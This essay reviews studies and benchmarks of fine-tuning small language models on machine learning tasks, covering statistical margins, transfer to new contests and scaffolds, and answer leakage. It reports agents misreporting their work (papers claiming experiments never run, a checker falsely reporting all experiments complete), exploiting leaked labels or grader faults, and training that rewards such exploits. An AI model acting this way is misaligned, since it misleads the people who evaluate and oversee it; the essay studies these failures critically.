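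Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none was valid. On integrity alone, 114 failed, most often because the paper did not match its code, the reported numbers contradicted the records, or the paper reported work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity rubric on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished, but the program checked only the experiments the agent had launched, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete although four planned experiments had never started.

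Success on these problems is hard to attribute to recall of a published solution. But a benchmark on which every agent scores zero measures gains poorly, since a fine-tuned model could improve greatly and still score zero. The share of rubric items passed is more useful. It ranged from 44% for GLM-5.3 to 84% for GPT-6 Astra on the rubric for completeness and scientific standards.

Format can affect that figure too. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, some of which lacked a dated plan written before the evaluation runs. Fine-tuning on similar assignments could teach a model to supply such files, which would raise its score without improving its science. An evaluator could guard against this by separately reporting results on the scientific targets, which only 83 submissions missed.

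To check the grading, Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' criticisms of papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but with only about 69% of those about scientific quality and impact that the rubrics covered. Because the comparison includes only points the scientists criticized, it would not reveal whether the judge was too harsh. None of the papers came from GPT-6 Astra, which was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent. Its lead may be real, but the check doesn't rule out that it favored its own work.

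Problems like these also become less useful as held-out tasks over time. Lee and colleagues have released the benchmark and the agents' attempts, so future models may train on them.

### How many tasks a test needs

RE-Bench has only seven environments. An evaluator might use two for training, two for development and three for testing. If the training had no effect and each environment was equally likely to go either way, the fine-tuned model would still beat the starting model on all three test environments one time in eight. With all seven environments in the test set, seven wins would happen by chance only one time in 128. It would therefore be better to keep RE-Bench whole for testing and use other tasks for development. The 71 attempts by human experts don't make winning every environment by chance less likely, because they add no environments.

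MLE-bench Lite also has few tasks (22), so with one run per task, each medal adds 4.5 percentage points to the score. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), a team of five small models won medals on four of these tasks (18.2%), while the best of the five alone won medals on three (13.6%).

Evaluators often run each task with three seeds, which gives 66 attempts. Suppose 33 of them win medals, for a medal rate of 50%. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of such an average:

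Var = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *T* is the number of runs per task. The first variance, σ_b², measures how much the agent's success rate differs between tasks, and σ_w² measures how much its results vary between runs of one task. For a pass-or-fail result with a 50% average, the two add up to 0.25. The share that comes from differences between tasks is called the intraclass correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Kaggle tasks may differ, but 0.5 is a reasonable value for an example, and it makes each variance 0.125:

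Var = 0.125/22 + 0.125/66 ≈ 0.0076

The standard error is the square root of this, about 8.7 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore has a margin of about 17 points on each side, running from 33% to 67%. At the two ends of the GAIA range, the margin would be about 15 and 19 points. Wrongly treating the 66 attempts as 66 independent tasks would have given a margin of only 12 points.

Three seeds on one task provide less evidence of general ability than one seed on each of three independent tasks, because the agent brings the same strengths and weaknesses to every attempt at a task. If it knows a good method for classifying photographs of dogs, it will probably use that method each time. Further attempts show how reliably it classifies dogs, but little about how it would handle audio recordings. In the extreme case, where the agent either always or never wins a medal on a given task,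 the second and third seeds add no information.

More seeds can't remove this uncertainty. Even with unlimited runs of the 22 tasks, the standard error in the example would be 7.5 points. Running each of MLE-bench's 75 tasks once would reduce it to about 5.8 at the same medal rate, and would take only nine more attempts than three runs of the Lite set. *Praxist* (2026) runs all 75 tasks once, and cautions that its medal rates don't estimate the variance between sweeps.

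The spread between seeds is not a full margin of error. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which evaluates a model trained for machine learning engineering, gives standard deviations from 0.00 to 8.57 points across three repeats of the 22 Lite tasks. A standard deviation of zero means the three totals were equal, but the result on 22 other tasks could still be very different. The spread between seeds is the right measure of chance if an evaluator only wants to know whether a model improved on these 22 tasks. Claims about research ability concern other tasks, and even the full margin understates the uncertainty in such claims, because the Lite tasks are the simplest contests in MLE-bench and not a random sample of research.

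Testing the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same tasks helps because the evaluator can compare them task by task. With one run per task, a net gain of six medals on 22 tasks is 27 percentage points. If the fine-tuned model won six new medals and lost none, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it won eight and lost two, the net gain would be the same, but the probability would be about 11%. With several seeds, the evaluator should first average each model's runs on each task and then compare the 22 pairs of averages.

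The tests that rule out the most explanations tend to have the fewest tasks. MLE-bench has 75, but PaperBench has 20 and Into the Unknown has 15. The transfer test in *Frontis-MA1* has ten, so its improvement from 50% to 70% is a difference of two tasks.

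## What training on machine learning tasks has transferred to

Several groups have trained small language models on machine learning tasks and tested them on tasks that differ to varying degrees from the training data. The gains carried over fairly well to new Kaggle contests and less reliably to new scaffolds. There is some evidence of gains on benchmarks with a different format, but it comes from only a handful of tasks. None of the four studies discussed below tested models on PaperBench, RE-Bench or open research problems.

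### Contests the model trained on

The training and test tasks are closest in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, which trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of 12 MLE-bench contests, for one to three days per contest. Each copy wrote programs in batches of 128, the contest's grader scored the valid ones, and that score was the reward. For each contest, the paper reports the best score the same grader gave to any of the final 128 programs.

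The trained model's result beat that of the untrained model running in AIDE on all 12 contests. In a contest to identify plants from their leaves, for example, the error measure fell from 0.884 to 0.124. The paper says that the trained model beat much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on eight contests, although I count seven from its published scores.

These are good solutions to 12 contests, but they're weak evidence of a better research agent. Some of the gain may come from using the test score to choose the submission, which an ordinary MLE-bench agent can't do.

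The training also rewarded some unhelpful habits. Programs that finish quickly return more rewards per hour, so ordinary training favored them. On a text-classification contest, the agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, even though slower methods scored better. When the researchers weighted each update by the program's running time, the agent found better solutions, though running times still tended to fall. On another contest, the agent wrote out the scoring formula and used it to search the test text directly, without training a model. Such habits could help on one contest but hurt on another. The researchers left generalization to new tasks for future work.

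### New Kaggle contests

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent on 45 Kaggle contests from MLE-Dojo and tested it on 14 others and on 60 contests from DSBench.

Their method, World Model RL, is meant to make reinforcement learning cheaper. Running every program the agent writes takes a lot of machine time, so the method usually replaces the run with a prediction. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the task and the program and predicts the result. Yang and colleagues describe the error in this prediction as follows:

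predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The system also actually runs about 10% of the groups of programs. It uses the results to fit an increasing function that corrects predicted scores to reduce their bias. To limit the effect of noise, it gives real results up to four times as much weight as predictions, depending on how inaccurate the corrected predictions have been. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this cut training compute from 1,174 to 349 GPU-hours.

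The agent learned only from its own attempts and their real or predicted scores, with no stronger model involved in the training. The results below are the average percentage of human entries that the agent beat, with eight attempts per contest.

| Starting model | Test | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | World Model RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14 MLE-Dojo contests | 7.3 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
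| Qwen3.5-4B | 60 DSBench contests | 17.1 | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 MLE-Dojo contests | 9.6 | 18.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 DSBench contests | 23.9 | 31.2 | 32.8 |

After training, the 9B model gained 8.9 points on DSBench and 12.0 on MLE-Dojo, while the 4B model gained more on DSBench than on MLE-Dojo. The DSBench gains should have been much smaller if the training had mostly taught quirks of MLE-Dojo, so they are good evidence that the agents got better at Kaggle contests in general. They are weaker evidence of improvement at other research, because both benchmarks consist of Kaggle contests and all the trained models used the same scaffold.

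Some of the test contests also call for familiar methods. The training set includes a contest on diagnosing plant diseases from photographs, and the test set includes one on diseases of cassava leaves. Adapting an existing image-recognition network would be a sensible approach to both. Yang and colleagues note that another test contest belongs to the same family as a training contest, with different data and a different metric. They compared the names of the DSBench and training contests, allowing for small spelling differences, and found no overlap. This check would miss two contests that used the same data under different titles.

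The test was harder than the training in one respect, because the agent had to handle larger datasets than it had trained on. Within each category, Yang and colleagues took the 20 contests with the smallest datasets, trained the agent on the 15 smallest and tested it on the other five.

The 9B model's score rose from 17.4 to 38.0 on tabular data, from 8.1 to 19.4 on text and from 3.4 to 7.4 on images. The main results don't include valid-submission rates, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from making valid submissions more often and how much from making better ones.

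### Unfamiliar scaffolds

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* comes closer to separating Kaggle skill from familiarity with a scaffold. Its method, SandMLE, speeds up reinforcement learning by shrinking the datasets. A group of AI agents turns real contests into synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. For instance, they turned a contest on recognizing animal species into a task on classifying road damage in blurred images, with 147 images in total. Average running time fell from 196 seconds on the original contests to 14 seconds on the synthetic tasks.

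The researchers made 848 training tasks from 60 contests in the medium, hard and development parts of MLE-bench, and tested the agent on the 22 contests in the Lite subset. The 60 appear to be all the contests outside Lite, 53 from the main benchmark and seven for development. The Lite contests were new to the agent, but they came from the same collection as the contests used to make the training tasks.

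The agent can earn a reward of up to 1. It gets up to 0.1 for putting its reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for producing a valid submission. The other 0.6 depends on passing thresholds for the median and for bronze, silver and gold medals. When the researchers rewarded only the format and gold-level results, all three models won as many medals as they had without training.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 seed contests. The next table shows how many Lite contests each version won a medal in. The reinforcement learning used the ReAct scaffold, and none of the agents were trained with the AIDE or AIRA scaffolds.

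| Model and scaffold | Untrained | Imitation of Claude | SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B, ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIRA | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B, ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIRA | 4 | 3 | 6 |

SandMLE never reduced the number of medals, and it added six across the four tests in unfamiliar scaffolds. No single row is convincing, because the largest difference is three contests, and even three wins with no losses would be that one-sided by chance a quarter of the time. The seven rows also aren't independent, since they share the same 22 contests.

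The 8B model's medals rose from three to five while its valid submissions fell from 15 to 14, so the gain doesn't come from more valid submissions. For the 30B model in ReAct, valid submissions rose from 15 to all 22, which could account for part of its improvement.

Changing the scaffold sometimes helped more than the training did. The untrained 14B model won medals in six contests with the AIDE scaffold, while the version trained with SandMLE won medals in five with ReAct. An evaluator who tested the untrained model only with ReAct could easily have credited the training with an ability that the untrained model would also have shown with a better scaffold.

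The researchers then tested the 14B and 30B models on 62 contests from MLE-Dojo, using both AIDE and MLE-Dojo's own scaffold. They scored the agents with HumanRank, which is based on an agent's position on the human leaderboards. MLE-Dojo includes contests from MLE-bench, so anyone relying on this result should check whether the test contests overlap with the 60 seeds.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions, untrained | Valid submissions, SandMLE | HumanRank, untrained | HumanRank, SandMLE |
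|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MLE-Dojo's own | 27.4% | 40.3% | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 74.2% | 75.8% | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, MLE-Dojo's own | 71.0% | 83.9% | 29.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIDE | 59.7% | 77.4% | 26.0 | 28.7 |

All four scores rose, but much of the improvement seems to come from more valid submissions. If invalid submissions count as zero, as the very low scores of the weakest models suggest, then dividing HumanRank by the valid-submission rate gives the average score of a valid submission. This average rose from 41 to 46 for the 30B model in MLE-Dojo's scaffold but fell in the other three cases, most sharply from 44 to 37 for the 30B model in AIDE. The models' work didn't necessarily get worse, since the newly valid submissions may have been on harder contests.

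Training to imitate Claude produced the clearest failure to transfer. It raised the 30B model from three medals to five in ReAct, but in MLE-Dojo's own scaffold the model's valid-submission rate fell from 71.0% to 17.7% and its HumanRank from 29.1 to 7.3. An evaluator who tested only in ReAct would have missed this drop. The drop was specific to MLE-Dojo's scaffold, because in AIDE the model did slightly better on MLE-Dojo than before training.

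This comparison doesn't prove that imitation generally transfers worse than reinforcement learning, because the imitation training used attempts at only 60 contests, while the reinforcement learning used 848 tasks. Cai and colleagues' study is a better test of imitation, since it used far more tasks and examples.

### Benchmarks with a different format

Cai and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 the training described earlier. Their 555 synthetic tasks came from 1,000 initial topics. GPT-5, the teacher, never improved on the starting program in 195 of the tasks, and it produced no valid solution in 72 of those.

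On MLGym itself, the training raised the average combined score by 5.7% for the 4B model, 9.1% for the 8B model and 5.9% for the 14B model. Much of this gain came from an increase in valid submissions. The 8B model's valid runs rose from 21 to 38 out of 39, and the 14B model's rose from 29 to 38. On eight tasks, the 14B model had submitted validly in every run before training. After training, it improved on five of these and got worse on three, including Breakout, where its score fell from 48.1 to 39.8.

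A model's average score on a task can rise sharply even when its valid runs score slightly lower. The 4B model's average score for predicting house prices rose from 0.596 to 0.880 after training. The average counts invalid runs as zero, so the untrained model's two valid runs must have averaged 0.894. The trained model scored exactly 0.880 in all three runs. So did an 8B model that had learned from a different teacher, and a trained Qwen2.5-3B got the same score. Models this different are unlikely to write equally accurate programs by coincidence, so they probably submitted the starting program supplied with the task.

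Some of the larger models' scores are too high to be believable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the averages imply that the 8B and 14B models each reached 100% accuracy in both of their valid runs. The 14B model must also have scored perfectly in two of its three image captioning runs. The captioning score measures overlap with captions written by people, so a perfect score means reproducing their wording almost exactly, which no model could do from the photographs alone. The agents very probably had access to the answers or found a fault in the scoring. The 4B model has no perfect scores on these tasks, so this problem can't explain its gain.

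The combined score is also hard to compare across experiments. Cai and colleagues report three averages for the untrained 8B model: 0.8915 in the main test, 1.0203 in the test of another teacher and 0.871 in a test with repeated training. They don't explain the differences, but the first two values appear to come from the same runs. In the maze task, for example, the model has one valid run out of three in both tests, but its average is three times as high in the second (24.981) as in the first (8.327). The first test apparently counts invalid runs as zero and the second leaves them out. The mix of models in the comparison may also have differed.

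These values span 0.149, while the 8B model's gain from training was only 0.081 in the main test. The gain can still be real, since each test evaluates the trained and untrained models the same way, but it would be a mistake to compare the trained model's score on one test with the untrained model's score on another.

The headline gain for the 8B model may also be partly due to luck in training. When Cai and colleagues trained it three separate times, the average gain was 4.4%, about half the original figure. The average gain for the 14B model was 4.0%.

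#### Results on MLAgentBench

A gain on MLAgentBench can't come only from familiarity with MLGym's commands. Cai and colleagues ran five MLAgentBench tasks three times with each model. The table lists the average score from each repeat in order and compares the gain with its standard error.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Mean gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.103, 0, 0.200 | 0.101 | 1.75 |
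| Qwen3-8B | 0, 0.133, 0 | 0.425, 0.219, 0 | 0.171 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.124, 0, 0.254 | 0.207, 0.469, 0.584 | 0.294 | 2.2 |

The standard error comes from the standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the untrained and trained scores:

SE = √(*s*₁²/3 + *s*₂²/3)

The 14B model's gain of 0.294 is 2.2 times its standard error, √(0.127²/3 + 0.193²/3) ≈ 0.133. With so few repeats, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so none of the three gains is statistically convincing on its own.

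The results are more persuasive together. The trained model scored higher in seven of the nine repeat-by-repeat comparisons, and both models scored zero in the other two. If the training had no effect, seven wins and no losses, or the reverse, would happen about 2% of the time. This supports a real improvement on these five tasks, but it doesn't show how the models would do on others.

The average may understate the 14B model's improvement. After training, the model solved a language-modelling task called BabyLM in two of three runs, but the published average of 0.420 can be reproduced only by counting that task as zero.

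Cai and colleagues' checks might also have missed some overlap between the training and test tasks. They compared only names and descriptions, and two tasks can share a dataset even when their descriptions differ. The six synthetic tasks they flagged all resembled MLGym tasks and supplied less than 0.9% of the training data. However, the prompt for generating the synthetic tasks named CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a collection of film reviews, as example datasets, and two of the five MLAgentBench test tasks use them. GPT-5 may not have reused these datasets in the synthetic tasks, and a direct comparison of the datasets would settle whether it did.

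#### Tuning a small language model

Cai and colleagues' third test, AutoResearch, gives the agent a program that trains a small language model. The agent has to choose settings that make the model better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The trained agents found better settings on their first attempt and reduced prediction error by 5% compared with the baselines.

Better persistence or debugging can't explain success on a first attempt. The agents may have learned from GPT-5 which settings tend to work, or they may have become more willing to use what they already knew. Either change would be more interesting than learning to submit a file correctly. But this is a single task, and the synthetic tasks probably gave the agents plenty of practice at choosing training settings, since that is such a common part of machine learning.

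#### How the failures changed

After training, badly formatted submissions replaced repeated useless edits as the most common failure. That would be surprising if the training had mainly taught MLGym's format. But an agent stuck repeating useless edits doesn't get far enough to make a formatting mistake, so the shift may only mean that the trained agents got further.

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B produced no valid submission on CIFAR-10. After training, it produced a valid submission, but with 10% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. On Breakout, the same model scored 28 before training but produced no valid submission afterwards.

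#### A weaker teacher

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with attempts by Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in place of GPT-5's. The gains on MLGym were smaller, at 3.0% for the 8B model and 3.2% for the 14B model. The 8B result is very weak evidence, since the model's score rose in one run, fell in another and hardly changed in the third. The 14B model improved in all three runs.

Training on Qwen3-32B's attempts may have passed on less skill because Qwen3-32B is a weaker teacher than GPT-5, or because there was less data. After filtering, its attempts supplied only 2,100 training examples, against 17,000 from GPT-5. Cai and colleagues also added attempts by GPT-5.4 to the original data for the 14B model. Its best-run score was then 7.0% above the untrained model's, compared with 1.8% for the original data alone. That experiment also changed both the teacher and the amount of data,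 so it can't separate their effects.

### How far the gains have carried

The table gives the most distant test in each study. The ten-task transfer test in Frontis-MA1 is too small to add much.

| Study | Training tasks | Source of examples or reward | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* | 12 MLE-bench contests, with a separate model for each | The contest's own grader | New attempts at the same contest | Better scores on all 12 |
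| Yang and colleagues | 45 Kaggle contests | Real and predicted scores of the model's own attempts | 60 DSBench contests in the same scaffold | 17.1 to 28.8 (4B) and 23.9 to 32.8 (9B) |
| *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* | 848 synthetic tasks based on 60 MLE-bench contests | Scores of the model's own attempts | 62 MLE-Dojo contests in two new scaffolds | HumanRank gains of 0.1 to 9.4 points |
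| Cai and colleagues | 555 synthetic tasks in MLGym's format | GPT-5's attempts | Five MLAgentBench tasks and AutoResearch | Gains of 0.101 to 0.294 on MLAgentBench and 5% on AutoResearch |

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. The models trained in these four studies had between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and many of them often failed to submit anything valid before training. Frontier models have less to gain from learning to submit valid solutions. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the frontier models already avoided endless editing and failed mostly because their solutions scored below the baseline. To improve, they would need to choose better methods or run better experiments, and none of these studies tested whether training on machine learning tasks would teach a frontier model to do that.

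## Leaked answers and exploited graders

A leaked answer or a weak grader can raise a score by a believable amount, which looks like an improvement in research skill. Perfect scores, like those of some of Cai and colleagues' agents on CIFAR-10, are easier to notice.

### How test answers can reach a model

Developers train language models on public text, which probably includes many Kaggle solutions because winners often post their code and explain their methods on the site. The correct labels may be public too. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues had to build new test sets for MLE-bench from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. Anyone who has the original training files therefore has the answers to those tests. In an early experiment, GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic data, reproduced several more.

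Benchmarks built from published papers have a similar problem. NatureBench asks an agent to beat the best result in a recent paper from a Nature journal. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) used 40 of its tasks, taken from papers that appeared before the models it tested. A model that remembers the paper already knows a method that works. Repeating that method shouldn't be enough, though, because the agent has to beat the published result by a set margin.

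Answers can also leak through the fine-tuning tasks. A developer who needs many tasks may ask a language model to rewrite existing ones, and a rewritten test task can have new wording but the same solution. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which searches for matching text missed paraphrased test questions.

The teacher model's attempts may leak answers even if the tasks don't. Suppose a teacher has learned from Kaggle posts which training method won a contest on identifying whales. It then uses the same method on a synthetic task about identifying dolphins and explains why. A student model trained on this attempt learns the winning approach to the whale contest, even though its training examples never mention whales.

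An agent can also learn about the test from the grader. If it sees its test score after every attempt, it can keep whichever changes happen to suit that test set. NatureBench allows unlimited queries to its grader and counts the best score in a run. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, the median run made 16 queries with one agent, 18 with a second and 8 with a third. At least a quarter of the second agent's runs made 96 or more.

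More queries can raise the best score by luck alone. If an agent submits 8 equally good solutions whose scores vary independently, the best score will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With 96 solutions, it will average about 2.5 above. The real effect is probably smaller, because similar solutions tend to score well or badly together on the same test set.

On MLE-bench, Brilliantov and colleagues measured how much agents gain when their final submission is chosen by its test score instead of by its results on the agent's own validation data. MLEvolve, an agent system running the model GLM 5.2, won medals in 39.2% of cases with validation-based selection and 50.0% with test-based selection, from the same work. The researchers' own agent, Malena, gained only 2.5 points, from 62.5% to 65.0%. A comparison that lets agents choose by test score would therefore favor MLEvolve.

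A benchmark's own files may contain the answers, as they did in three of the 30 MLE-bench tasks that Brilliantov and colleagues used. In a contest on finding structures in kidney tissue, the test folder included the outlines the agent was supposed to draw. A contest on locating phones supplied the log that the true positions came from, and one on recognizing gestures left the labels in the test samples. MLE-bench's maintainers had documented these faults but left them so that existing leaderboard results would stay valid. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the tasks before comparing Malena with other systems.

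### How fine-tuning can make a memorized solution usable

Fine-tuning can change how well a model uses what it remembers from pretraining. What the model saw in pretraining can therefore affect a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning, even though it is the same for both versions.

A model that has read the winners' explanations of an old contest may still score zero on it because it can't get a program to run. If fine-tuning on unrelated tasks teaches it to read error messages and submit a valid file, it can carry out the winning method and earn a gold medal. The improvement is real, and the fine-tuning data contained no leaked answers. On a new contest, however, the model would have these skills but no winning method to follow.

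This counts as elicitation in a narrow sense, because the model already had the information. But the training brought out knowledge of one solution, so a safety assessor who takes the medal as evidence that the model can find such solutions itself will overestimate its research ability.

Comparing gains on old and new tasks can help detect remembered solutions. Suppose fine-tuning raises the medal rate from 10% to 40% on old contests, but only from 10% to 20% on contests held after the developer collected the pretraining data. Remembered solutions could then explain up to 20 of the 30 percentage points gained on the old contests. They might explain less, since an agent that has learned to use modern software may also find old contests easier. The two sets should therefore be as similar as possible in subject, difficulty and length. Problems with no published answer provide a stronger test,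 but few exist.

### Disguising the contest

A model that relies on recognizing a contest should do worse if the evaluator disguises it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 MLE-bench contests by hand, removing the contest names, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o, in the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

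This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't matching contest names to memorized solutions on a large scale, but it doesn't exclude a smaller effect. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the true drop could have been as large as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals.

The agent also still had the data. A folder of whale photographs or an unusual set of column names can identify a contest even if the description doesn't. Renaming the columns would help with tables, but photographs are hard to disguise without changing the task. A model may also use a winning idea without knowing which contest it came from.

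Chan and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on the descriptions. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so they measured the probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to the text of each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. This measure of familiarity did not correlate with the agent's score on the contest.

That result is reassuring but hard to interpret, because contests differ in ways other than familiarity. If the most discussed contests were also the hardest, familiarity could have helped GPT-4o without producing a correlation. Chan and colleagues made no guarantees about later models.

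Both checks would be more useful for judging fine-tuning if evaluators ran them before and after it. If the rewritten descriptions didn't change the starting model's score but lowered the fine-tuned model's score, that would suggest the training had made the model benefit more from recognizing old contests.

### Comparing the agent's code with published solutions

MLE-bench uses a program called Dolos to check for plagiarism by comparing the agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the contest. Chan and colleagues disqualify any attempt with a similarity above 60% and examine it further. They found no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions in their experiments.

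Brilliantov and colleagues point out that Dolos's usual similarity score can miss partial copying because it divides the code two files share by all the code in either file. If an agent copies its entire 200-token program from a 5,000-token notebook, the score is only 200/5,000, or 4%. They instead divided the shared code by the length of the shorter file, which gives 100% in this example, and also measured the longest matching stretch.

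They compared Malena's code with 1,350 human solutions from the 30 contests, making 924,750 pairs. They also compared human solutions with each other, and flagged a pair as suspicious only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of those human comparisons on both measures. No pair met this criterion.

The check is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. That number implies that 685 files from the agent were each compared with every human solution, including those for unrelated contests. If the files were spread evenly across the contests, only about one pair in 30 would come from the same contest. The other pairs, such as a whale-recognition program and a solution for predicting taxi fares, provide little evidence about copying.

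It is also surprising that no pairs exceeded both limits. If Malena's code had resembled human notebooks as much as those notebooks resemble one another, at least a couple of thousand pairs should have done so by chance. The agent seems to write in a noticeably different style, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely but also means that a copied method could look very different from the original.

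The biggest gap in this kind of check is that it misses remembered ideas that the agent expresses in new code. Brilliantov and colleagues describe an example from a contest on diagnosing eye disease. Malena arrived at the same technique with two underlying models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It predicted labels for the unlabelled test images and used those predictions as extra training data. None of the three comparison methods did this in any of their runs on this contest.

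Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery, and the technique is sensible for the task. But they also list it among the methods that agents borrow from the Kaggle community. Both models could have learned it from the same posts, and the code would look original whether they had or not.

#### One attempt against a full day

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared short and long attempts. The comparison is relevant to contamination, although they didn't design it to test for that. A model that could simply write out a winning solution shouldn't need much time to experiment.

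With GLM 5.2, attempts limited to a single session of up to six hours and one full training run won medals 36.8% of the time. Malena, which could keep experimenting for 24 hours, won medals in 59.4% of attempts. It also outperformed a series of separate short attempts with the same total time by 11.9 points. Much of its success therefore depended on work done during the run.

These comparisons used the original versions of 29 MLE-bench tasks, including the three with leaked labels. An agent with more time has more chances to find such labels. The three tasks could account for at most 10.3 points, which is less than half of the first difference but most of the second. But Malena did better than the separate attempts on 11 tasks, so the leaks can't be the whole explanation. On the repaired set of 30 tasks, Malena's medal rate was 62.5%, although one repair made a task easier by restoring missing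 data.

Better results from longer runs are only weak evidence that an agent is not relying on remembered ideas, because an agent that knows the winning method may still need hours to debug it, train the model and combine several versions.

### What a search of the training data covers

An overlap search looks for test material in the training data, while a code comparison looks in the agent's output. The simplest overlap search looks for long sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data, as Cai and colleagues did with their synthetic tasks. Evaluators can also compare numerical representations of the texts' meanings, which catches some paraphrases.

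Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-27B on long command-line tasks. AI agents generated 1,535 tasks from documentation, code repositories and reports of software problems. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task twice, and the researchers kept 2,852 of the attempts. They checked for overlap with their benchmarks before training. The training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 14.2 points to 55.8%.

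The overlap check makes it less likely that the gain came from test tasks in the new training data. But it can't show what Qwen3.5-27B had already seen in pretraining, or where DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher model, learned the methods in its attempts. If the teacher had seen a solution to a test task, it could have used the same approach on a different training task without repeating any recognizable text.

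Searching the teacher's attempts for known solutions to the test tasks would help detect leaks, especially if people read the closest matches. A leaked idea would still be hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise. For example, every good teacher will suggest starting with a pretrained image model, and many winning solutions do so. A rare combination of methods, or a numerical setting that the supplied data give no reason to choose, would be more suspicious.

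The agent's transcripts can provide similar clues, such as a reference to a data file that exists in the original Kaggle contest but not in the version the agent received. Evaluators should look for these clues in successful runs as well as failed ones.

### How training can reward exploiting the grader

Automatic graders make reinforcement learning possible because they can score thousands of attempts with little effort. But training rewards whatever raises the score, which may include exploiting a fault in the grader or the test data.

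Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Six use sound methods and score 0.70, and the other two exploit a leak and score 0.95. Many training methods compare each attempt with the group's average, here about 0.76. Training then makes the exploiting attempts more likely, because they are 0.19 above the average, and the sound attempts less likely, because they are 0.06 below it. Over many rounds, the model can learn to look for leaks.

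A student model trained to imitate a teacher can also learn to exploit the grader, even though it never receives a reward itself. If a fifth of the teacher's attempts exploit the grader, and the developer keeps only the higher-scoring half, exploits could make up two fifths of the training examples.

One safeguard is to find faults in the tasks before training. In Zou and colleagues' system, an agent that had no part in building a task tries to solve it without seeing the reference solution or the private tests. A reviewer then looks for leaked information, inconsistent scoring and work already completed in the task's files. The system revises the task and tests it again. This catches only the faults that the trial agent finds, and a model may find others during training.

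Training can also move a student model toward the preferences of the language model that grades it. Zou and colleagues tested their student on VitaBench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to play the customer and to judge the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also been the student's teacher. The student's score rose by 11.3 points, but some of that gain could come from learning to communicate in a way that DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles or grades well. Using a different judge would help to check this.

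Fine-tuning doesn't always make agents more willing to trust a bad score. In one of Zou and colleagues' case studies, the agent had to combine views of a scene from several positions into one three-dimensional model. It couldn't see the real score, so it had to invent its own measure of progress. The model without fine-tuning kept mainly points close to the first view, scored 0.90 on its own measure and stopped after 12 minutes. But its reconstruction left out surfaces visible only from other positions.

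The fine-tuned model first produced a similar solution that scored 0.99 on its own measure. It then checked where the points came from, found that the measure might reward copying one view, and devised a better test. Its final accuracy on the hidden scenes was 77.7 out of 100, compared with 48.0 for the untrained model. Each model had only one run, so this doesn't show how often the training would help.

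### How often agents take an optional shortcut

Prasad and colleagues built tasks with known shortcuts to measure this behaviour. An agent can see its score on a public test set, but a second test set stays hidden. The shortcut raises the public score but doesn't work on the hidden data. Each dataset is a table with 50 numerical features and between 100 and 100,000 rows.

In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as one person or device, and sources appear in both the training data and the public test. The value to predict is:

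*y* = β·*x* + *b* + noise

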